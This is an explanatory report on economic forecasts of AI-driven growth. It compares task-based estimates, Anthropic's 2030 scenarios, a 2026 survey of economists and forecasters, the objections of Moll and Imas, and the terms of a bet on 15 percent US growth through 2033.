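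Recent experience also suggests that the last few tasks in a job can take a long time to automate. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, and they are paid more, because they do more than read scans. His other example is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a US military research agency held a race for them in 2005.

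### Whether the computer industry is a ceiling

Jones and Tonetti describe their two simulations as extremes and expect the real path to be a mixture of the two. The faster one is optimistic for physical work. Computers improved so quickly largely because engineers could keep shrinking transistors, and nursing and bricklaying have no comparable source of improvement.

For cognitive work, it could be too slow. When capital's share of income is stable, the model implies roughly that

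*growth of output per person = human improvement + x / (1 − σ)*

With human improvement at 0.5 percent a year and σ at 0.3, growth of 10 percent requires machines to take over about 7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth of 30 percent requires them to take over at least 21 percent a year, or 15 percent if σ is 0.5. The required rate would be higher if machines were scarce. At 21 percent a year, people's share of all tasks would fall from 19 percent to about 2 percent within a decade.

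That is twelve times the historical rate for private business and five times the rate for computers. Yet on the Remote Labor Index, AI agents became able within 13 months to do about 40 percent of the projects they had previously failed. The comparison favors AI, because the index measures what agents can do on remote projects, while *x* counts tasks that firms have actually handed over. Still, it shows that one industry's past does not limit how fast AI can become able to do new tasks. The model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect much of this progress.

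Human improvement could also be faster than the model allows. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5 percent a year by introspection, to fit the low baseline in their historical accounts. Each extra percentage point of human improvement would add a full point to growth. Coey suggests that people and AI may work on bottleneck tasks together, in which case AI would raise human productivity at the tasks that limit output. For example, an electrician who gets instant advice from an AI system might finish a job sooner, even though the system does none of the physical work.

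Coey's largest objection is that the model treats all ideas alike, so AI research cannot speed itself up separately from other research, as it can in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues. Coey also suggests counting AI systems as digital workers whose number grows with investment, as in GATE. Modeling AI research separately and adding digital workers would both speed up growth in the model, but even with more digital workers, physical tasks would limit output until robots could do them too.

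Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones mainly about robots. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as calming an elderly patient with dementia during the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blog's author expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs in order to grow, arguing that robots now learn well enough and mainly lack training data, computing power and better hardware. Energy and other physical limits would then replace human labour as the weak links, and σ between human tasks would no longer matter. Even so, the author forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, four years after the end of a ten-year window that starts in 2026.

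## Task-by-task estimates, from Acemoglu to the Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Jones and Tonetti started from seventy years of past automation, but most forecasts for the next few years start from estimates about AI. An economist estimates the share of tasks AI can affect, the share of those tasks for which firms will use it, and how much it saves each time, then multiplies the three. Because capability and use are separate inputs, economists can estimate what a capability jump would do to growth if firms were slow to adopt AI.

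A standard result called Hulten's theorem justifies the multiplication. Suppose that charting patients' vital signs accounts for 2 percent of an economy's spending and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce about 0.2 percent more with the same people and machines. Adding up the savings on all tasks gives

*rise in TFP ≈ labour share × share of tasks AI can affect × share of those done with AI × saving on each*

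The labour share appears because the savings are on labour, which is only part of the cost of output. The result is a one-off rise in the level of TFP, which economists spread over the years firms take to adopt the technology.

### A tenfold disagreement

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024, estimated that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got ten times as much. The table shows both sets of inputs, as listed in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

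| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of those on which using AI pays | 23 percent | 50 percent |
| Average saving on labour costs | 27 percent | 40 percent |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5 percent | 57 percent |
| Rise in TFP over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent |
| Extra TFP growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

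The first input accounts for about half of the gap. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study that rated whether language models could greatly shorten each task. The 60 percent comes from research on the abilities that jobs require, and it measures a share of tasks, not of GDP. Aghion and Bunel assume the two shares are similar, which makes this the weakest of their changes.

Aghion and Bunel have a better case on the second input. Both estimates rely on a study of computer vision, which found that US firms would save money by using it on only 23 percent of suitable tasks at the prices of the time. Acemoglu kept that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assumed that the cost would fall by 22 percent a year, the recent trend for computing, which raises the share to about 50 percent within ten years. If the cost halved every year, the share would reach 80 percent.

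Acemoglu estimated the saving on each task by averaging a 14 percent gain among customer service workers and a 40 percent gain in a writing experiment. Aghion and Bunel added a trial in which programmers gained 56 percent. They also noted that the customer service workers' gain had grown to about 25 percent after a few months.

When Aghion and Bunel combined the lowest values they considered plausible, they got 0.07 percentage points a year, the same as Acemoglu. The highest values gave 1.24 points. They also tried a method that needs no task data, assuming that AI would repeat the effect of an earlier technology. This gave 1.3 points a year based on electricity in Europe and 0.8 based on computers in the United States.

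The experiments behind both estimates tested AI tools from 2023 or earlier, which suggested text or code to a person who did the job. None tested whether an agent could complete a project by itself, as the Remote Labor Index does.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is the technical report behind the three Anthropic scenarios. The Anthropic Institute, which published it, is part of a company that sells AI and whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. The report does not argue for that figure, and it attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. Charles Jones, who co-wrote it, is also the economist behind the weak-link model. Acemoglu was among the outside economists who commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the results.

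In this model, "diffusion" is the share of instances of a task that people or firms do with AI. If hospitals use AI to draft 40 percent of their discharge instructions, diffusion for that task is 40 percent. The gain on each instance done with AI is expressed as a logarithm, so a gain of 0.80 means that a dollar buys e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as much of the task as before.

All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI affecting 14 percent of tasks and doing 10 percent of the work on those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all work. The 14 percent comes from records of what people use Claude for at work, and the 10 percent is a cautious reading of Census Bureau surveys of firms. Because the first figure already depends on how people use AI, multiplying it by the second may count slow adoption twice. Korinek and colleagues themselves call the 14 percent conservative.

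| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion | | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Log gain | | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| TFP above the path without AI | | 0.7 percent | 3.1 percent | 13.4 percent |
| GDP above the path without AI | | 1.6 percent | 8.3 percent | 32.4 percent |
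| GDP growth over the last twelve months | 2.0 percent | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Labour share of income | 60.0 percent | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Unemployment | 3.8 percent | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

Even the extreme scenario falls short of explosive growth and belongs on the slower transformative path. Its growth would have to speed up further to reach the 19 percent a year in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff.

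AI does 30 percent of all work in the extreme scenario (0.5 × 0.6), the same share that Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply (0.60 × 0.50). They estimated that this would add less than 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. The extreme scenario has twice the gain per task, and nearly all of that gain arrives in three and a half years instead of ten. The rest of the difference in growth comes from capital, which the TFP formula leaves out.

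Shifting tasks from people to AI requires building more machines. In the extreme scenario, the US capital stock is 56 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, which adds more to GDP than the rise in TFP. Capital is worth 3.5 times annual GDP in the model, so the addition is about $66 trillion. Building that in three and a half years would take about half of US GDP every year, on top of normal investment.

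Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rental price. They acknowledge that saving at historical rates would not provide that much capital in five years, but argue that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and which takes only a year or two to build. If supply rises by 1 percent instead of 3, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32.4 to 21.3 percent. Even this smaller gain requires a third more capital than normal, so the 15.4 percent growth rate is the least credible number in the table.

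The unemployment figures depend on assumptions about the labour market. In the model, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, such as management, sales, office work and most professions, which employ 62 percent of US workers. As AI takes over tasks in these occupations, some workers have to find jobs elsewhere, which takes time. In the extreme scenario, 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 percent lower than it would be without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34 percent higher. If cognitive wages could fall at once to a level where employers would hire everyone, only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but their pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI. GDP would be 36.6 percent higher than without AI, so the labour market assumptions affect workers far more than they affect growth.

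### A capability jump without the adoption

Suppose AI becomes as capable as in the extreme scenario, but firms adopt it only as widely as in the modest one. The first-order formula gives

*extreme scenario: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.144*

*extreme capability, modest diffusion: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.048*

The rise in TFP falls from about 14 percent to about 5 percent, or from 13 to 4 percent using the exact formula. The other combinations show how much each input contributes.

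| Rise in TFP by 2030 | Diffusion 0.2 | Diffusion 0.4 | Diffusion 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest capability | 0.7 percent | 1.4 percent | 2.2 percent |
| Substantial capability | 1.6 percent | 3.2 percent | 4.9 percent |
| Extreme capability | 4.8 percent | 9.6 percent | 14.4 percent |

Going from modest to extreme capability multiplies the gain by almost seven, while going from modest to extreme diffusion triples it. A capability jump would therefore have a visible effect even if adoption were slow. But a 5 percent rise in TFP could come from either extremely capable AI that is little used or moderately capable AI that is widely used.

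The effect on GDP again depends on capital. Solving the model's equations for extreme capability and modest diffusion, with no extra unemployment, puts GDP about 12 percent above its path without AI if capital is as plentiful as Korinek and colleagues assume. If the capital stock does not respond to AI, the gain is about 3 percent. Across these two cases, growth until 2030 would average somewhere between 3 and 5 percent a year, instead of the usual 2.

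The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas expect something similar in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They accept that an explosion in capability is already happening, but consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

The example assumes that capability does not affect diffusion, which is probably too pessimistic. A hospital has more reason to settle who is liable when AI halves the cost of a task than when it cuts the cost by a tenth. Firms would also tend to start with the tasks on which AI saves most, so the average gain could be higher when diffusion is low. Both effects would bring the result closer to the extreme scenario. However, getting a regulator's approval or installing a new hospital records system can take just as long for an excellent model as for a mediocre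 one.

### Why research adds so little

AI also speeds up research in the model, but in the extreme scenario this leaves the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Research spending is a fixed share of GDP, apart from a slow upward trend that is the same with and without AI, so if AI makes the economy a third larger, the research budget also grows by a third. The stock of ideas grows by only 1.67 percent a year without AI, and by 2.02 percent a year at the end of the extreme scenario. Even if the larger budget became permanent, the stock of ideas would end up only about 10 percent larger, after decades, because ideas get harder to find.

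This result depends mostly on Korinek and colleagues' assumption that AI lowers the cost of research by as much as it lowers the cost of everything else, although research involves far more cognitive work than the average industry. If AI instead multiplied research input by ten, the same equation implies that ideas would at first grow by nearly 17 percent a year, and the stock of ideas would eventually more than double. Laboratory work and other physical tasks may well prevent a tenfold increase, but Korinek and colleagues assume that limit without testing it.

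In the model, new ideas also do not help AI take over more tasks. Korinek and colleagues chose in advance how the share of tasks AI affects and the gain on each would change over time. Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve their successors, but the model can include this only if those chosen values are set higher. The model therefore cannot produce the runaway growth that Davidson, Korinek and others simulated in a separate paper. Korinek and colleagues call their research effects a likely lower bound, and more than one outside reviewer told them they may be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

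### Robots, recessions and the years after 2030

The model stops in 2030, six years short of a ten-year horizon starting in 2026, mainly because it covers only cognitive tasks and assumes no rapid progress in robotics. As a rough guide to later years, the formula puts TFP about 30 percent above the path without AI if AI did every cognitive task at the extreme scenario's gain of 0.80. The gap is already 13 percent in 2030 and widening by about 6 points a year, so TFP would reach that level in two or three more years. After that, growth would fall back unless the gain on each task kept rising or robots brought similar savings to physical work, so growth of 15 percent a year in 2029 is not evidence of 15 percent in 2035.

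The scenarios also omit recessions, financial crises and government responses. A ban on new data centres would slow growth, as would a recession in which consumers spent less because of AI's effects on jobs. Several reviewers noted that the model also leaves out the extra demand from building data centres, which would raise growth. Some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data.

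### What the data for 2026 can tell

The three scenarios have the same shares of tasks and diffusion in mid-2026 and differ mainly in how quickly those shares grow. Putting the paper's growth curves into the first-order formula shows when the scenarios diverge.

| Rise in TFP due to AI, at the start of | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.3 percent | 0.4 percent | 0.8 percent |
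| 2028 | 0.4 percent | 0.9 percent | 2.7 percent |
| 2029 | 0.5 percent | 1.8 percent | 7.1 percent |
| 2030 | 0.7 percent | 3.2 percent | 14.4 percent |

At the start of 2027, the modest and extreme scenarios are only half a percentage point apart. Ordinary variation in TFP and later revisions to the statistics can easily be that large. During 2027, the extreme scenario adds almost two points to TFP growth, which would be hard to miss once that year's figures were complete. The modest and substantial scenarios are much harder to tell apart and might still look alike in 2028.

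Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI's effects for the Federal Reserve, mostly in June 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found little effect so far on jobs or national productivity, and attributed a recent rise in productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI. All three scenarios predict small effects in 2026, so this finding is not evidence against the extreme one.

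The labour share might give an earlier signal, because automation moves a worker's whole wage to capital even when the cost saving is small. In the substantial scenario, the labour share falls by about one percentage point a year. The US labour share recently fell almost as fast, but an ordinary swing in profits could also explain that.

According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly capability, diffusion and the gains on each task are rising, though other economic shocks could hide the early signs. The formula multiplies these three quantities, so measuring them directly would reveal a fast rise sooner than GDP would.

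### What the American public expects

In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults about the model's inputs. It asked when AI would do each of eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, as well as a skilled professional. The typical respondent expected AI to do six of them that well by 2030. Respondents also expected people to use AI for about 40 percent of the work it could do, and to finish a suitable task in about two thirds of the usual time.

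Korinek and colleagues ran the model on the answers of each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI and growth of 5.3 percent in the final year, very close to the substantial scenario. Growth ranged from 3 to 10 percent for the middle half of respondents. The model calculated these figures from respondents' answers; respondents were not asked to forecast GDP themselves.

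The results also depend on how the survey measured capability. Six tasks out of eight translates into 71 percent of cognitive work. But when people employed in cognitive occupations estimated the share of their own working time spent on tasks that AI could do as well as they could by 2030, the median answer was 27 percent. Using that figure in the first-order formula, with the other median answers unchanged, lowers the rise in TFP from 4.6 percent to 1.8 percent.

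## The 2026 forecasting survey and a bet on US growth through 2033

People who forecast US growth directly give lower figures than the 5.3 percent that Korinek and colleagues derived from the August 2026 poll. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the US public between October 2025 and February 2026. The typical respondent expected US growth of only 3 to 4 percent a year up to 2030, even if AI outperformed people at most mental and physical work by then. Several prominent people in the AI industry expect growth at least three times as high, and in August 2026 five people bet $300,000 on a closely related question.

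The AI specialists included 27 who worked at AI companies and 25 who studied AI policy at research organisations. The survey took about eight hours on average, and Karger and colleagues paid the economists and AI specialists $100 an hour. Only about 3 percent of the experts they invited finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents. This lowered the economists' main growth forecast from 3.5 to 3.3 percent.

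### What AI can do in the rapid scenario

Karger and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, automated researchers finish years of work in months, weeks or days, and develop custom-made cancer cures, among other results. AI does at least as well as any freelance programmer, paralegal, bookkeeper or call-centre worker. A single AI agent can write a Pulitzer-quality novel, turn it into a film and negotiate both contracts. Other agents can run the publishing house and the film studio as well as highly competent chief executives.

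The scenario also includes physical work. Driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. Robots can navigate any home, make a hot drink, wash the dishes and repair the plumbing, all without guidance and faster and more reliably than most people. Such a robot could presumably bathe a hospital patient, the task that AI cannot do in Anthropic's nursing example. These abilities go far beyond those of AI in late 2026, which still fails most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

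An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and the computing costs no more than that professional's 2025 salary for the same working time. Karger and colleagues also told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it. Regulation, social norms or the work of fitting AI into firms could delay its use.

### The growth forecasts

The brackets show the typical low and high estimates. Respondents thought growth had a 10 percent chance of falling below their low estimate and a 10 percent chance of exceeding their high one.

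| Group | Average chance given to the rapid scenario | Growth to 2030, all scenarios considered | Growth to 2030 in the rapid scenario | Growth to 2050 in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent (1.2 to 5.5) | 3.5 percent (1.0 to 7.0) |
| AI specialists | 16 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent (2.2 to 6.5) | 5.3 percent (2.3 to 9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 13 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent (2.0 to 6.0) | 4.0 percent (1.0 to 7.0) |
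| Public | 18 percent | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent (2.0 to 6.0) | 4.5 percent (2.5 to 7.1) |

Growth of 3.5 percent would be high for the modern United States but below the 4.06 percent average of 1951 to 1973. Under the economists' forecasts, the economy in 2050 would be 25 percent larger in the rapid scenario than in their forecasts for all scenarios considered together. No group's typical forecast was close to 30 percent annual growth, although a quarter of the AI specialists expected 10 percent or more by 2050 in the rapid scenario.

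The survey's "2030" figures are average annual growth over 2025 to 2029, and its "2050" figures cover 2045 to 2049. AI has to reach the rapid level only by the end of 2030, a year after the first period ends. Two of that period's five years were also over, or nearly so, before AI could have had much effect. If the economy grew by 2 percent in both 2025 and 2026, an average of 3.3 percent would require growth of 4.2 percent a year from 2027 to 2029. Karger and colleagues did not ask about the early 2030s, when such a jump in capability would be most likely to affect growth. The survey is therefore good evidence that economists expect no growth explosion before 2030 or in the late 2040s, but weaker evidence about the years between.

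### Why economists expected so little extra growth

The economists' most common explanation was that firms would adopt AI slowly and unevenly, as they had adopted electricity, cars and personal computers. Many also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres. One wrote that power plants and robots "need to be built first". Others expected trade wars, an ageing population and lower immigration to offset part of the gain.

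Some respondents thought that rapid progress could reduce growth by causing social unrest or mass unemployment. One economist described a possible loss of control over AI that would destroy most of human civilisation. The low end of the range for the rapid scenario therefore includes catastrophes as well as disappointing growth.

Economists also forecast how much people would use AI, so their growth forecasts can be checked against their forecasts of AI use. They expected generative AI to assist with 24 percent of US working hours in 2030 in the rapid scenario and 8 percent in the slow one, a difference of 16 percentage points. Acemoglu, and Aghion and Bunel, assumed savings per task of 27 to 40 percent. With those savings and a labour share of about 0.6, Acemoglu's formula implies that the additional AI use would raise TFP by 2.6 to 3.9 percent over five years, or 0.5 to 0.8 points a year.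 The economists forecast TFP growth one point higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, which is, if anything, slightly high for the amount of AI use they expected.

The economists' forecast is therefore low mainly because they expected people to do three quarters of their work without AI, even though AI could do much of it better. But the savings in this calculation come from tools that help a person with a task. An AI system that did the whole task could save much more, and the economists' figures allow for little of that.

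### Whether respondents took the scenario at face value

Many respondents seem to have answered about a weaker scenario than the one described. Karger and colleagues read the written explanations and found that people who departed from the description usually assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. That is a reasonable guess about the real future, but it removes the robots that would do the physical work that holds back growth in weak-link models.

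The employment forecasts follow the same pattern. In the rapid scenario, AI can outdo every paralegal and administrative worker, yet economists expected business and analytical jobs to make up 20 or 21 percent of the labour force in both 2030 and 2050, about the same as in 2025. They expected unemployment of 6 percent. Respondents also ranked occupations by how much they expected employment to grow by 2030, and the economists' rankings hardly changed when they had to assume rapid progress. Slow adoption could explain the 2030 forecasts, but it explains the 2050 forecasts less convincingly.

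Some forecasts for the rapid scenario show large effects, which suggests that the economists were imagining real change. They expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, and workers' share of output to fall to 45 percent.

A careful reader of the scenario could also have predicted modest growth. The scenario caps the cost of AI only at a human salary, and replacing a human bookkeeper with an AI that cost as much would save nothing. It also describes how good AI is but not how many copies the world's chips could run. In GATE and similar models, growth depends heavily on both cost and quantity, so two people who accepted the whole scenario could still expect very different economies.

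Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that showing respondents a chart of past growth as they typed their forecasts may have kept their answers close to past rates. The researchers contacted experts whose answers looked inconsistent or extreme and invited them to reconsider. This lowered the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario only slightly, from 3.5 to 3.3 percent.

### A dispute about AI or about economics

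Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes how the economist Tom Cunningham collected published forecasts of AI's effect on growth and sorted the forecasters into two groups, "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". He concluded that the groups disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion.

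In the 2026 forecasting survey, about 84 percent of the total spread in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16 percent came from economists expecting different growth in the same AI scenario, and only 0.3 percent came from disagreement about which scenario would happen.

That last figure is small partly because economists expected growth to differ so little between the scenarios. Their typical forecast was 3.3 percent growth in the rapid scenario and 2.0 percent in the slow one. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Those two cutoffs are about 13 percentage points apart, and moving that much probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one raises expected growth by less than 0.2 points. For someone who expected 30 percent growth in the rapid scenario,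 the same move would add almost 4 points. Disagreement about how fast AI will progress therefore leads to large differences in growth forecasts only among people who think capable AI would transform growth.

An appendix to the survey separates economists by how likely they thought rapid progress was. Those who gave it an above-average chance expected growth of 3.3 percent in the rapid scenario, and the others expected 3.5 percent. The economists who thought rapid progress more likely therefore did not expect a larger economic effect by 2030, which supports Karger and colleagues against Cunningham. They did forecast somewhat higher growth for 2050, at 4.0 percent compared with 3.3 percent for the others.

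About 23 percent of economists, 36 percent of AI specialists and 29 percent of superforecasters expected growth of at least 5 percent to 2030 in the rapid scenario. They also expected far fewer adults to be working than the other respondents did. Among superforecasters, the high-growth group expected only 30 percent of adults to be in the labour force by 2050, and the rest expected 59 percent. The high-growth group had just ten members, so the exact numbers mean little. But its members seem to have pictured AI that replaces workers, while the others pictured AI that works alongside them. Growth models also produce explosive growth only if AI replaces workers.

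A separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026. Its economists typically gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, twice the typical figure in the main survey, but their growth forecasts were no higher. They expected growth of only 3.0 percent to 2030 if the scenario happened. Computer scientists on the panel expected 5.0 percent, and a quarter of them expected at least 9.3 percent. The two panels had different members, so the higher probability does not prove that anyone changed their mind.

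Asterisk suggests that the two camps differ more in their starting assumptions than in their beliefs about AI. Superforecasters in the survey relied most on past growth. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady growth of about 2 percent a year per person needs very strong evidence to forecast 15 percent, and better benchmark scores don't provide it. In October 2026, even after a year of fast progress, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported a Forecasting Research Institute finding that about 80 percent of each group surveyed expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026.

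### Forecasts of double-digit growth

Forecasts from inside the AI industry are much higher. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei's figure of 10 to 15 percent a year. They also cite an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that the coming decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond", and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Elon Musk endorsed Douglas's advice.

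Moll and Imas interpret Douglas's remark as a forecast of 100 percent growth a year, but the words they quote don't include a time period. Two doublings in a decade would require growth of about 15 percent a year and three would require 23 percent, so the remark is as consistent with Amodei's forecast as with a doubling every year.

Most of these statements are also about what could happen. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", according to EconoTimes. That is close to the figure in Anthropic's extreme scenario, which the company did not assign a probability. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, mentions Epoch AI's suggestion that growth could exceed 20 percent a year under certain conditions, and the investment firm ARK Invest's forecast that 7 percent is plausible. Someone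 could think 15 percent growth is possible and still agree with the economists about the most likely outcome.

Other forecasters expect a moderate rise. The labour economist Gad Levanon predicts that growth will average 3 to 4 percent through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). Moll and Imas, both sceptics of explosive growth, use a baseline of 4 to 5 percent, which they stress is not a forecast. Their baseline is still higher than the growth that economists in the survey expected under rapid AI progress.

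Moll and Imas recommend deciding first how much richer the economy will be in 15 years and working out the growth rate from that. Doubling in that time requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise requires 16.6 percent. They expect most people to choose lower growth rates after seeing these multiples. This method helps prevent careless forecasts, but a tenfold rise can seem absurd simply because no rich country has experienced one. The same reliance on the past may have affected the survey.

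### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model with ordinary-looking numbers can produce explosive growth once capital replaces labour. But they argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years in the real world would require five conditions to hold, and they do not expect all five to hold.

Rapid economic growth would require fast automation across the whole economy. Automating software companies within a year would not be enough, because hospitals, builders and shops account for much more of GDP. The survey's economists doubted this condition most, since slow adoption was their most common reason for expecting modest growth.

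**Fast growth depends on continued high spending on whatever AI automates.** Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth of each kind of output, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose output of automated goods grows by 40 percent a year and everything else grows by 2 percent. If automated goods take 30 percent of spending, the economy grows by 13.4 percent. If they become so cheap that their share falls to 10 percent, it grows by only 5.8 percent. Moll and Imas list several things people could spend on instead: work too messy to automate, scarce physical inputs, and "relational" goods, which people value because a person provides them. A patient might pay extra for a human nurse even if a robot were just as skilled.

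This condition is the hardest to dismiss because it does not depend on AI having any weakness. Robots could take over the messy jobs, but they could not create more land in Manhattan or make customers stop caring who is singing. Even so, people would have to devote a very large share of their spending to such things for overall growth to stay in single digits while everything else grew explosively.

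Moll and Imas reject the comparison between AI and a million new workers joining the economy, partly because new workers spend their wages, while an AI system buys nothing for itself. If income moves from workers to the owners of AI, the owners must spend or invest it, or firms will have no reason to expand.

Explosive growth would require much more investment. To keep its capital at about three times annual GDP while growing by 2.5 percent a year, the United States has to add capital worth about 7.5 percent of GDP annually, after replacing what wears out. At 15 percent growth it would have to add 45 percent of GDP, and at 30 percent growth 90 percent, which would leave almost nothing to consume. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that are much cheaper for what they produce, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume. Such machines would also earn a higher return per dollar, so investors would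 have good reason to fund them.

**No AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value.** For attacks alone to reduce growth from 15 to 10 percent in one year, they would have to destroy more than 4 percent of that year's output, well over $1 trillion. To keep growth at 10 percent, they would have to destroy a larger share the next year, because growth would return to 15 percent if the share stayed the same. Repairs would also add to GDP. Fear of attacks could reduce growth more than the damage itself, since a hospital that did not trust AI with its records would not automate, but that is a reason to doubt fast automation rather than a separate obstacle.

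Explosive growth does not seem to require explosive technological progress from automated research, although faster research would certainly help. Cheap AI workers are enough in Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, and Moll and Imas's own textbook example relies on the same mechanism.

A list of conditions that must all hold can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each of the five had an 80 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 33 percent. But they are linked, because fast automation would raise profits, which would attract investment, some of it in research. The case against double-digit growth is strongest on the first three conditions and would be nearly as strong without the other two.

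### Gains that GDP leaves out

Moll and Imas add that GDP may miss part of what people gain from AI. Suppose a family pays an accountant $300 a year and switches to an AI service that does the same job for $20. The family is better off by $280 however statisticians record the change. If they treat the two as the same service, they record a large fall in price and no fall in real output. If they treat the AI service as a new product, they record $300 less accounting and $20 of the new service, so measured output falls until the family spends the $280 it saved.

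Larger gains could be even harder to measure. GDP includes what patients and insurers pay for a drug but not the value of the extra years of life it provides. If AI found a cheap cure for a common cancer, spending on cancer care might even fall. People's lives could therefore improve greatly while growth stayed near 4 percent.

The survey's economists did not, however, expect a large improvement in people's lives that GDP would miss. Karger and colleagues asked them to forecast Americans' average life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. It was 6.7 in 2024, and they expected 6.5 in both 2030 and 2050 in the rapid scenario. Satisfaction is a crude measure, and it can fall because people lose jobs or status even as medicine improves, but the forecast gives no evidence that economists expected such an improvement.

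### The terms of the bet

Moll bet money on his view. The parties agreed the bet on the social network X on 15 and 16 August 2026, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms for three separate pairs.

| Bets on fast growth | Stake | Bets against it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill, a philosopher | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
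| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

Imas is not a party. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter *Q* up to the end of 2033,

*real US GDP per person in Q ≥ 1.15 × its highest level in any quarter up to Q − 4*

where *Q* − 4 is the same quarter a year earlier. If the economy has been growing steadily, this means growth of at least 15 percent in a year. The comparison with the previous peak prevents a recovery from a recession from deciding the bet. If output per person fell by 10 percent and then rose by 20 percent within a year, it would be only 8 percent above the old peak, and the fast-growth side would not win.

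The parties use the Bureau of Economic Analysis's official US GDP figures. Only humans count toward the population, even if the statistics one day include AI systems. The fast-growth side can win as soon as a qualifying figure appears, while the other side has to wait for the first estimate for the last quarter of 2033, due in early 2034. If growth is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties wait for the Bureau's third estimate for that quarter. They adjust the payments for consumer prices, and no one holds the money in the meantime. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks.

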